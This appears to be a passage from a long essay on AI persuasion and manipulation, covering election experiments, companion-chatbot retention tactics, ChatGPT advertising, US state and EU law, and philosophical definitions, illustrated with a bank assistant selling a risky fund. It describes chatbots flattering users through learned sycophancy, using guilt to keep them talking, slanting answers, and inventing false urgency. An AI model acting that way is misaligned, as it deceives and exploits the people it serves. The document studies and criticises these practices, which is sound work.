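The best reply to the sceptics is that most of their evidence concerns messages people can ignore. An advertisement lasts a few seconds and can't respond when a viewer thinks of an objection. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned chatbots that form relationships with people only in a footnote, where they called the possibility "entirely speculative". By 2025 Simon and Altay had given such relationships their own section, though they still expected the effect on politics to be limited because people seldom change their political views to match even a spouse's. That is fair evidence about party loyalty, but a spouse can have considerable influence over how someone spends money or whether they see a doctor.

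Large experiments on political conversations with AI followed in December 2025. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that chatbots often moved opposition voters by 10 points or more, whereas Kalla and Broockman found zero effect for ordinary campaigning. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) offers a possible explanation: the training that makes chatbots useful may also give them qualities that get past people's vigilance, even when the chatbot is accurate and nobody intends to deceive. If this hypothesis is right, the defences Mercier describes may not work as well against a chatbot as against a stranger's post.

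The psychologist Tom Stafford finds the same experiments reassuring. In *Language models are persuasive* (2025), he concedes that dialogue persuades better than broadcasting and that AI can now supply it on a large scale. But he notes that the models persuaded people mainly with facts and arguments, which is how people ought to be persuaded. He also doubts that the shifts in opinion will last, because the experiments relied on people's reports of their own views, and voters in a real campaign also hear from the other side.

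Later work complicates the claim that conversation makes chatbots especially persuasive. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which neither a long exchange with a chatbot nor a customised message was more persuasive than one basic argument. Cost is less of an obstacle than it was. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate that persuading people by chatbot costs $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, though campaigns can still expand traditional methods more easily.

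Limited attention is the sceptics' strongest argument when a campaign has to recruit its own listeners, because the participants in these experiments were paid to talk. But someone who asks an assistant about a candidate is already giving it their attention. Simon and Altay answer that no AI company has offered political parties access to such users. They can't rule out that a company would slant its own system, but they expect the public to notice "all but the subtlest attempts".

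Those who consider the danger serious fear subtle attempts. Suppose one voter in ten relies on an assistant with a slight slant, and it moves one in ten of those voters from one candidate to the other. Only 1 per cent of the electorate has switched, but the gap between the candidates has changed by 2 points. That could decide a close election, and ordinary polling error would hide it. Simon and Altay argue that mass persuasion in 2024 would have left clearer traces, but they concede that the evidence "does not exclude more subtle forms of AI influence". Sceptics can fairly add that a lack of traces is not evidence of influence either.

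### Findings that would embarrass the sceptics

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". This is close to the ability that OpenAI once placed at the top of its persuasion scale. The writer Scott Alexander objects that there is no particular reason evolution would have brought humans to the limit of such skills. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability depends on training and tools as well as biology, and that people can use AI to improve. A fair test of this prediction would compare a model with experienced salespeople or negotiators, with real but small sums at stake.

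Evidence of a lasting change in behaviour among people who chose to use a chatbot would weaken this case even more, because it would address the doubts about both attention and self-reported opinions. So would evidence that a popular assistant with a hidden slant had changed its users' decisions without their noticing.

Stafford's optimism depends on truth having an advantage, at least in the long run. Yet *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models can also talk people into false beliefs, and Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots were as persuasive when lying as when telling the truth. Stafford expects people to stop trusting models that mislead them, but people would first have to find out that they had been misled.

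Narayanan and Kapoor write that the predicted manipulation of elections has not materialised. They also admit that the spread of AI companions, and the harm done by chatbots that flatter and agree with their users, surprised most observers, including sceptics.

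## The case that AI products themselves are the manipulators

The third position starts with the AI companions and flattering chatbots that surprised the sceptics. It holds that a company selling a product can manipulate its own customers, with no fraudster or foreign agency involved. People who take this view worry more about what an ordinary app does to a lonely customer than about what a future model might do to an electorate.

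### From revenue to flattery

A companion chatbot, designed for friendship, romance or emotional support, might cost $10 a month. If 10 per cent of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for ten months and pays $100. If the company cuts cancellations to 8 per cent, the average rises to twelve and a half months and $125. Making people slightly more reluctant to leave therefore raises revenue per customer by a quarter. Advertising adds another incentive, because every extra conversation is another chance to show an advertisement, and a sponsor might pay still more to influence the chatbot's answers.

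Suppose the company tests two versions of the chatbot. When a user says good night, the first replies "Sleep well", while the second tells her it will miss her and asks what is on her mind. Fewer people cancel with the second version, so the company releases it to everyone. This can happen without anyone at the company intending to manipulate her or reading a single conversation. Post-training on users' ratings can produce a related behavior, sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. An operator could also write the tactic into the system prompt.

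Memory makes these tactics more effective. If a chatbot remembers that a woman's husband died in March and that she finds Sundays hardest, it can comfort her on Sundays, and its operator can schedule a discount offer for Sunday afternoon. She may follow the chatbot's advice more readily because it seems to know her, and cancelling may feel like abandoning a friend. A bill analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) describes chatbots that track users' "intimate details and preferences" while serving millions of people as friends, mentors or romantic partners. It also acknowledges that nobody knows the full effects.

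This is plausible, but it shows only that companies have a motive and the means to manipulate users, and some of their incentives discourage it. Long conversations use computing power that the company must pay for, so the most profitable customer on a flat subscription is one who rarely chats. A business will drop an assistant that flatters its accountants into making errors. The argument is strongest for companion apps, where much of what customers pay for is the feeling of being liked, and flattery doesn't lead to errors they would discover.

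On this view, AI products also need a different kind of safeguard from the capability thresholds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote. A product's propensity to manipulate matters most, because even a mediocre persuader can, over six months, harm someone who trusts it. A framework designed to detect misuse will not catch a product that manipulates people while working as its maker intended.

### Advertising comes to ChatGPT

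OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, that it would test advertisements. The test began on 9 February for logged-in adults in the United States on the free version or Go, a low-cost subscription, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By the end of August, the advertising business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published in October, reports a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. OpenAI aims for $100 billion a year by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

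OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It labels ads, separates them from the answer and keeps conversations private from advertisers. For the test, it excluded accounts of users it knew or predicted to be under 18, and kept ads away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. In its January principles, OpenAI also responds to the argument about incentives, saying "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

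If OpenAI keeps these promises, ChatGPT will not secretly favour a pension fund that pays OpenAI. Outsiders would struggle to check this because users see only the answer ChatGPT gave, not the one it would have given without advertisers. Researchers could ask the same questions on free accounts and on the more expensive, ad-free accounts, then see whether the free accounts' answers favour advertisers more. This test would be imperfect if the accounts ran different models.

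The promises also leave OpenAI free to use a conversation to choose the advertisement beneath it. The company matches advertisements to the topic and, depending on the user's settings, to past chats. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation. Most campaigns now use bids per click or bids aimed at an outcome such as a sale, so OpenAI has a financial reason to find the moment when a user is ready to buy. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) mentions guardrails that help keep advertisements out of emotionally vulnerable conversations. These guardrails are sensible, but they depend on recognising when a user is vulnerable, and a less scrupulous company could use the same ability to sell.

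In September 2026, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let a person who clicks on an advertisement talk to an agent sponsored by the business (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). The promise about ChatGPT's answers offers little protection here, because the conversation is itself the advertisement. The customer should at least know who is paying, since OpenAI's policy is to label all its advertising.

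None of this contradicts Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, in which he declined to rule out advertising. According to The State of Brand, he called advertising "a last resort" the following year, which wasn't a promise to avoid it either. But in 2023 Altman could cite the lack of an advertising incentive as a reason to trust OpenAI, whereas the company now asks people to rely on its rules for managing that incentive.

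### From disclosure to rules on conduct

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to supply information about their chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). According to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*, the orders cover how the companies make money from user engagement, develop characters and test for harm. The inquiry is a study that concentrates on children and teenagers, and it involves no prohibitions or accusations of lawbreaking.

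The first state laws relied mainly on disclosure. New York's has applied since 5 November 2025 and protects users of any age. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours afterwards. AI companions must also have a protocol for responding to users' suicidal thoughts.

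California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, has a similar suicide protocol and requires disclosure wherever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. For users the operator knows are minors, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexual content. An earlier version addressed the commercial incentive. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would have required operators to take reasonable steps against encouraging more use and against giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique that keeps people playing slot machines. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed.

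Much of it came back in 2026, but only for children. On 10 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. New York followed on 28 October with a law against twelve "unsafe" features. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes New York's law as farther-reaching than earlier restrictions. The table compares the two laws, using the texts in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

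| Tactic | California, SB 1119 | New York, S9051-B |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | No excessive praise out of proportion to the context | No flattery or sycophancy |
| Prolonging use | No discouraging breaks; default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day | No pursuit of engagement at the expense of safety guardrails |
| Selling | No purchases framed as necessary to keep the relationship; no advertising targeted with personal information from chats | No separate rule, though a ban on emotional appeals would cover some sales tactics |
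| Memory | Off unless a parent turns it on, with looser rules from age 16 | No use of health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before |
| Apparent intimacy | No claims to be human or to feel emotion; no romantic interest | No suggestion of being human, being alive or having a relationship with the user |

The table closely follows the commercial argument. Because the laws regulate the tactic, either state's attorney general could bring a case without showing that a chatbot changed what a child believed or did. Google DeepMind's threshold does depend on such an effect.

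California requires "reasonable measures" to prevent most of the conduct in the table, with penalties of up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation. New York bans its twelve features outright, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Both laws cover more than apps sold as companions. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect California's law to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because its definition depends on whether a system can meet social needs. New York's law covers almost any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation, except narrow tools such as customer service bots.

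Neither of the 2026 laws is in force yet. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the duties in California's begin on 1 July. The amendment that deletes SB 243's rules for minors is not delayed, so there appears to be a six-month gap in which California no longer requires break reminders for children and does not yet limit their sessions.

Adults get much less protection. A company can still flatter a 70-year-old widower, remember which days are hardest for him and sell to him on those days, provided it has checked his age, complies with the older rules on disclosure and suicide, and stays within general consumer law. The argument about incentives applies to anyone who can pay, although protecting children first makes political sense.

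The federal GUARD Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar companion chatbots for minors and require age checks. A year later, Levy still described Congress as "doing little to regulate AI". China's internet regulator published broader draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would have prohibited emotional manipulation and required providers to watch for dependence, intervene in serious cases and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. It covered adults as well, with additional protection for children and the elderly.

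### What the critics of these rules say

Many people enjoy their companion chatbots, know that they are software, and would miss them. Businesses of all kinds try to be liked. A barber who remembers a customer's children and asks him to come back next month is building loyalty, and people don't call that manipulation. Critics can reply that a barber doesn't test thousands of farewells to find the one that customers can't walk away from, and isn't available at three in the morning. That is a fair objection to particular tactics, but it gives no reason to object to companionship or to a memory that the user wants.

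New York's law is open to criticism on this point. If a 16-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she has asthma, it may not use that fact when she asks for a training plan on Wednesday, even though doing so would make the advice safer. The ban on "personal opinions" would arguably stop it from telling her which of two novels it prefers, even if she asks. The law also burdens adults, because companies must check their ages before offering them the same features. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the law limits the intrusion by requiring at least one method that doesn't rely on government ID and by making companies delete the data.

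Newsom himself raised the concern about overreach in 2025, when he vetoed a stricter bill. That bill, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (California Legislature, 2025), would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that this could amount to a ban on minors using such tools at all. SB 1119 partly meets his objection, since it regulates chatbot behaviour and lets parents change the default limits. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an early version unless legislators amended it, but also called the bill "an important step in the right direction" (*SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026). OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

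Rules about what a chatbot may say to a user also raise a free speech question. A December 2025 executive order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on First Amendment grounds, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. States can answer that they are regulating the design of a commercial product for children. That defence looks stronger for California's ban on purchases framed as the price of a relationship than for New York's ban on opinions.

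Finally, critics can point out that deceiving customers is already illegal. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults. Supporters of new rules reply that such cases come after the harm and can take years, and that a compliment or a well-timed question may contain no false statement. If the states win using laws that predate chatbots, the case for new laws will be weaker, especially for adults.

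## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Whether a truthful compliment that helps sell something also manipulates the customer depends on the definition of manipulation, and so does the evidence to look for. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that points out manipulative tactics to chatbot users, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective hidden from them. On this definition, an experiment in which a chatbot openly argues for a candidate would not be evidence about manipulation, however far it moves voters. A chatbot that flatters everyone because training rewarded flattery, with no further aim, may not count as manipulative either. A definition based on exploiting psychological weaknesses would include the flattery and might include the campaign chatbot, depending on its tactics.

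### The rival accounts

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion, which leaves a person only one acceptable choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) lists tactics that people commonly call manipulation, including guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration, peer pressure and making someone doubt their own judgement. It is hard to find a definition that covers all of these without also including innocent behaviour.

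The most influential account treats manipulation as hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The companion article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), gives the example of Facebook letting advertisers reach teenagers at moments when they feel "worthless". A girl who sees an advertisement for a slimming product at such a moment doesn't know why it appeared then, so she can't take that into account.

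Nagging is the best counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. A teenager who pesters her parents for a new phone hides neither the pestering nor what she wants, yet many people would call it manipulation. The same is true of most guilt trips. This matters for companion chatbots because a chatbot that tells a user how much it will miss her does so openly.

Robert Noggle's 1996 account focuses on the state of mind that the influence produces. It describes manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. On this account, Iago manipulates Othello by making him suspicious without any basis, and a guilt trip is manipulative if it makes someone feel far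 guiltier than they should.

Nagging is also hard to explain in terms of false beliefs or misplaced emotions, since a parent who buys the phone to get some peace need not have either. Noggle replied in 2025 with a broader theory, in which manipulation works by inducing mistakes, including giving in against one's own better judgement. That may describe some worn-down parents, but a parent who decides that a quiet week is worth the price of a phone has arguably made no mistake.

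Philosophers who favour this approach also disagree about how to judge what is faulty. Some go by the influencer's own view, so an adviser who sincerely believes in a terrible investment doesn't manipulate the clients who buy it. Others use an objective standard, under which he might be manipulating them. The first standard is hard to apply to a language model, which may have no view of its own.

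In *Rethinking Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk focuses instead on the manipulator's attitude. He argues that manipulators choose a method of influence because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person a reason to comply. He used to call this carelessness, but switched to "indifference" because the earlier word suggested lazy manipulators rather than cunning ones. His account fits nagging well, because a teenager who keeps repeating a request isn't trying to give her parents reasons to agree.

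Klenk's test works less well for a car dealer who tells customers everything about a car, including its faults, only because he has found that honesty sells cars. He is indifferent to their reasons and would lie if lying worked better. Under the test, he seems to be manipulating his customers even though he gives them the information they need.

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who introduced the idea of a "nudge" with the economist Richard Thaler, doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed a legal right against manipulation in 2025, and thinks an approximate definition is enough if it identifies the forms that governments should regulate. His applications include AI, deepfakes and "sludge", which means deliberately making something harder to do so that fewer people do it.

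A rough definition is enough to identify a fake deadline as manipulation, but it is less help with a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90 per cent survival rate, knowing that more patients agree when they hear this than when they hear that 10 per cent die. Both statements are true, and the surgeon has to begin with one of them. Philosophers have argued for years about whether such framing is manipulative, and an AI assistant that answers millions of medical and financial questions will constantly face the same choice.

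### What it means for a model to intend something

Human cases suggest that manipulation requires little conscious intention. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and this seems to be their purpose, though Joan doesn't consciously intend it. Small children also manipulate adults without elaborate plans.

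Software that keeps whichever "good night" message loses the fewest subscribers has even less intention than Joan. If a person had picked that message deliberately, we would call it manipulation. One could conclude that machines, lacking intentions, don't manipulate, or that manipulation never required an intention. One could also blame designers who took too little care over what their system might learn.

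Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break the problem into incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. To find one, researchers can draw a diagram of causes and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through a person's mind. For a chatbot trained on user ratings, the path could be:

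reply → user's mood → rating → reward

The chatbot therefore has an incentive to improve the user's mood, whether or not the reply is good. But it might never learn to act on this incentive, so the diagram doesn't prove that the chatbot manipulates anyone.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition doesn't depend on whether the system is conscious, and it suggests a test. Suppose a chatbot's flattery stops working on a user who is about to leave. If the chatbot switches to guilt and then to a cliffhanger, and each change keeps her talking, it seems to be planning to keep her. If it just carries on flattering her, the flattery looks more like a habit. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent or how much planning is enough. But defining manipulation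 without intent would also cause problems, because the definition could then include a covert and harmful action that a system took once by accident while trying actions at random in training.

Carroll and colleagues think that influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation. If people know about the influence, they call it persuasion when people accept it and coercion when they don't. That would make the teenager's nagging coercion, which seems too strong a word. It is also unclear what a person has to be unaware of. Hardly anyone understands how a language model works, so in one sense nearly everything it does to people is covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) recommends a more modest role for covertness, as a useful but fallible sign of manipulation.

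Judging whether influence is harmful requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, and the choice of comparison is often political. If a news app makes its readers more left-wing, for example, researchers could compare them with users of a rival app or with people who use no news app. Some researchers avoid this choice by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition would also cover a program that teaches students maths by choosing exercises for them.

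### Harm from the method and harm from the result

El-Sayed's group, most of them at Google DeepMind, avoid the question of what a model intends by defining manipulative outputs. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, count an output as manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change what a person does, believes or prefers.
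2. It does this by misrepresenting information or by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics, the mental shortcuts people use to make decisions.
3. It is likely to damage the person's ability to decide well and independently.

Process harm comes from the way a system influences someone, while outcome harm comes from what the person does as a result. If an assistant uses sound evidence to persuade a man to eat more healthily and he then develops an eating disorder, there is an outcome harm but no process harm. If the assistant had instead frightened him with invented statistics, there would be a process harm even if he became healthier.

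Company rules mostly target outcomes, for instance by forbidding a model from encouraging self-harm. This works in clear cases, but advice to count calories can help one user and endanger another who is already underweight, and the developer often can't tell which user is which. A developer can look for manipulative methods without knowing the outcome for each user.

The table shows the mechanisms of persuasion that El-Sayed and colleagues identify, with some of their examples and their ranking by risk of process harm.

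| Mechanism | Examples | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human, fake expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, guilt, gaslighting, threats | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | Saying "I", simulating emotion | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Politeness, flattery, sycophancy | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, framing, cherry-picking | Intermediate |
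| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to their views | Lower |

Personalisation comes last because tailoring an argument to a person can improve it. For example, it is reasonable to tell a traveller in a hurry that the train is faster than the car. But personalisation can also strengthen the other mechanisms, as when a chatbot uses information about someone's anxiety to target them with frightening messages.

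The list is easy to misuse because it includes politeness, so a researcher who simply counted mechanisms would find one in almost every conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that their ranking "is not an exact science" and that reasoning and manipulation often appear together, as when a fitness coach cites good medical evidence and also shames a client about her body. Labeling particular tactics therefore makes more sense than labeling whole conversations.

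### What EU law forbids

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans some manipulative AI, and has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission published guidelines on it two days later, which are not binding, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
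2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, like an image that flashes by too fast to notice.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision that the person would not otherwise have made.
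4. This causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission interprets "purposefully" loosely, even though the word seems to require intent. A system can qualify when no human meant it to manipulate anyone, for example because it learned the technique from its training data. The guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues on this point. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban applies without any intention to manipulate. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the provider has taken suitable precautions. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist.

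The requirement of significant harm narrows the law more than any other condition. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on factors such as how severe it is, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that pushes users to exercise excessively without rest or water. If a heart attack is a foreseeable result, the ban applies even if the provider only wanted to make people healthier. A companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, could also be banned. A companion app that is merely appealing and engaging is allowed under this ban, provided it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

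The guidelines also permit a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, on the ground that any discomfort is temporary and the benefits outweigh it. On the hidden-influence account, this is a clear case of manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) is therefore better understood as banning a harmful subset of manipulation than as defining it.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Loneliness doesn't count as such a situation because anyone can be lonely, but the Commission says Article 5(1)(a) may cover AI that exploits it.

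National authorities enforce these bans, and anyone affected can complain to them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so severe, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. The Council gave final approval to amendments to the Act in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A new ban in Article 5 took effect on 2 December. It covers AI-generated sexual and intimate content made without consent, and child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The new ban does not address influence over people's decisions.

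### One fund and four sales pitches

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has €40,000 in savings and plans to retire in seven years. She asks her bank's AI assistant where to invest the money, and the assistant steers her towards a risky fund. The fund returned an average of 9 per cent a year over the past decade but lost 35 per cent in one of those years. In the first three versions of the conversation, the bank earns €800 if she buys.

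- Full disclosure: the assistant tells her the average return, the loss in the bad year and the bank's commission.
- Selected facts: on the bank's instructions, it tells her the average return and leaves out the bad year and the commission.
- False urgency: on the bank's instructions, it tells her that the fund closes to new investors at midnight, which is untrue.
- Learned flattery: she says she likes the look of the fund, and the assistant praises her instinct for markets. The bank didn't ask for this and earns the same whatever she buys. The model learned in training that people give high ratings to praise.

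| Test | Full disclosure | Selected facts | False urgency | Learned flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, unless she could easily find out | Yes | Only if she doesn't notice its effect |
| Faulty mental state | No | Yes, if the missing facts matter | Yes | Yes, if it makes her overconfident |
| Indifference to reasons | No, if the aim is to inform her | Yes, if the bank only wants a sale | Yes | Yes |
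| Sunstein's legal right | No | Depends on the wording | Yes | Depends on the wording |
| Incentive, intent, covertness, harm | Not covert | All four, if she is harmed | All four, if she is harmed | Incentive, but intent is doubtful |
| Process harm | No | Yes | Yes, higher risk | Some |
| Article 5(1)(a) | No | Only if significant harm is likely | Only if significant harm is likely | Same, with an exception for incidental cases |

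Even with full disclosure, another year like the bad one would cost her €14,000, but she would have known the risk. False urgency is the easiest case for the philosophers, and only the legal test depends on how much she might lose. Flattery shows why Klenk's approach is useful for AI. Training selected the praise because it earned high ratings, whether or not it gave anyone a good reason to invest, so it is hard to identify the deliberate manipulator that some accounts require.

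The selected facts are harder to judge. They count as manipulation under most of the tests, but for different reasons, so small changes to the story can lead to different answers. Suppose the bank lists its commissions on a page that any customer can find in a minute. The case for manipulation becomes much weaker under the hidden-influence account, because she could easily have learned of the bank's interest. It is unchanged under Noggle's account if she still pays too little attention to the risk.

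Or suppose the employee who wrote the instructions sincerely believes that mentioning one bad year only distracts people and scares them away from good investments. If the influencer's own standards decide what is faulty, leaving out the loss was not manipulative. By an objective standard it probably was, since a 35 per cent fall matters a great deal to someone who will soon live on the money. Under Klenk's test, the omission might also not count as manipulation, because the employee was trying to show her what he took to be the best reasons. He would find it harder to defend the hidden commission that way.

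If the fund then does well and suits her, there is no outcome harm, but the process harm remains because she decided without facts she needed and thought the advice was neutral.

Every answer leaves something out, and nobody wants a bank's assistant to recite the whole prospectus, but the bank can't use this to defend every omission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a crowded underground train. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to shove a rival candidate out of the door. A sensible rule is that the assistant may leave out facts to keep an answer short, but not because they would put the customer off buying.

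The law is less likely than the philosophers to treat this case as manipulation. The Commission's guidelines say that an informed decision requires knowledge of the risks and benefits of each option, which she didn't have. The likely harm might be significant if she invests most of her retirement savings, but it almost certainly isn't if she invests €200. EU consumer law may protect her better, since it has no significant-harm threshold. The guidelines note that under consumer law even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way.

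Such cases may also be common, since chatbots in the large political experiments persuaded people mainly with factual claims. Fact-checkers would find nothing false in the saver's conversation. To show hidden influence, investigators would need the bank's instructions and its commission agreement. To show a faulty mental state, they could ask her afterwards how much the fund lost in its worst year and who profits from the sale. To apply Klenk's account, they would need to know why the bank chose those facts, perhaps from internal emails or sales tests.

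Researchers who control the system prompt can more simply run the same conversation many times, both with and without the commission in the instructions, and compare how often the assistant mentions the bad year. If it does so in 90 per cent of conversations without the commission and 40 per cent with it, the commission is influencing what customers hear, whether or not the model intends this.

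## How far a conversation with AI shifts people's views

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure how far people's stated views move after a chatbot has argued with them. Few give the chatbot a hidden goal or check whether it misled anyone. The measured shifts range from about 1 point to more than 20. Much of this variation comes from the topic and from whether the researchers or the participants chose it.

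### Three elections and a ballot question

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, asked Americans to rate their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). Participants picked the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them, wrote about it, and then had a three-round conversation with a chatbot. A random half got a chatbot that argued for Harris, and the rest got one that argued for Trump. Both chatbots had the participant's written answers and could address them. Among the 2,306 people who finished, those who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who had talked to the pro-Harris one.

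The researchers ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs.

| Contest | Participants | Gap between the two groups, in points | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president: Harris or Trump | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canada: Carney or Poilievre | 1,530 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
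| Poland: Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | 2,118 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Massachusetts: psychedelics, people without strong views | 193 | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |

The Canadian and Polish totals include people whose chatbot had modified instructions, while the gaps are for the standard version.

These figures are gaps between two chatbots arguing for opposite sides. If both are equally persuasive, a gap of 10 points means that each moved its listeners by about 5. Researchers usually measure an advertisement against no advertisement, so comparing the full gap with an advertising effect overstates the chatbot's relative influence. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) offers a fairer comparison. It reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after talking to a chatbot arguing for her, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested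 in 2016 and 2020.

The table suggests that chatbots move people most on questions they have thought about least. Nearly every American had an opinion of Trump by 2024, while few probably had a settled view on psychedelics. This pattern implies that voters would be easier to sway in a local referendum than in a presidential race, and Simon and Altay concede that AI could matter more where little other information circulates. But the experiments also differed in country, model and timing, so familiarity may not fully explain the pattern.

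Nature Asia (2025) reports that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the study's supplement, the researchers in the American experiment told people that the AI was neutral and revealed its instructions only afterwards. If people lower their guard with an adviser they believe is neutral, the 2.9 points are partly due to hidden influence.

The journal's referees questioned how much such shifts matter. In the published review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), one doubts that 2 or 3 points would make much difference in a national election full of competing messages. Another notes that a supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little. Voting intentions also shifted, however. Canadians who had talked to the pro-Carney chatbot were 8 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who had talked to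 the chatbot supporting his opponent. The equivalent difference for Harris was 3 points.

### Against campaign advertisements

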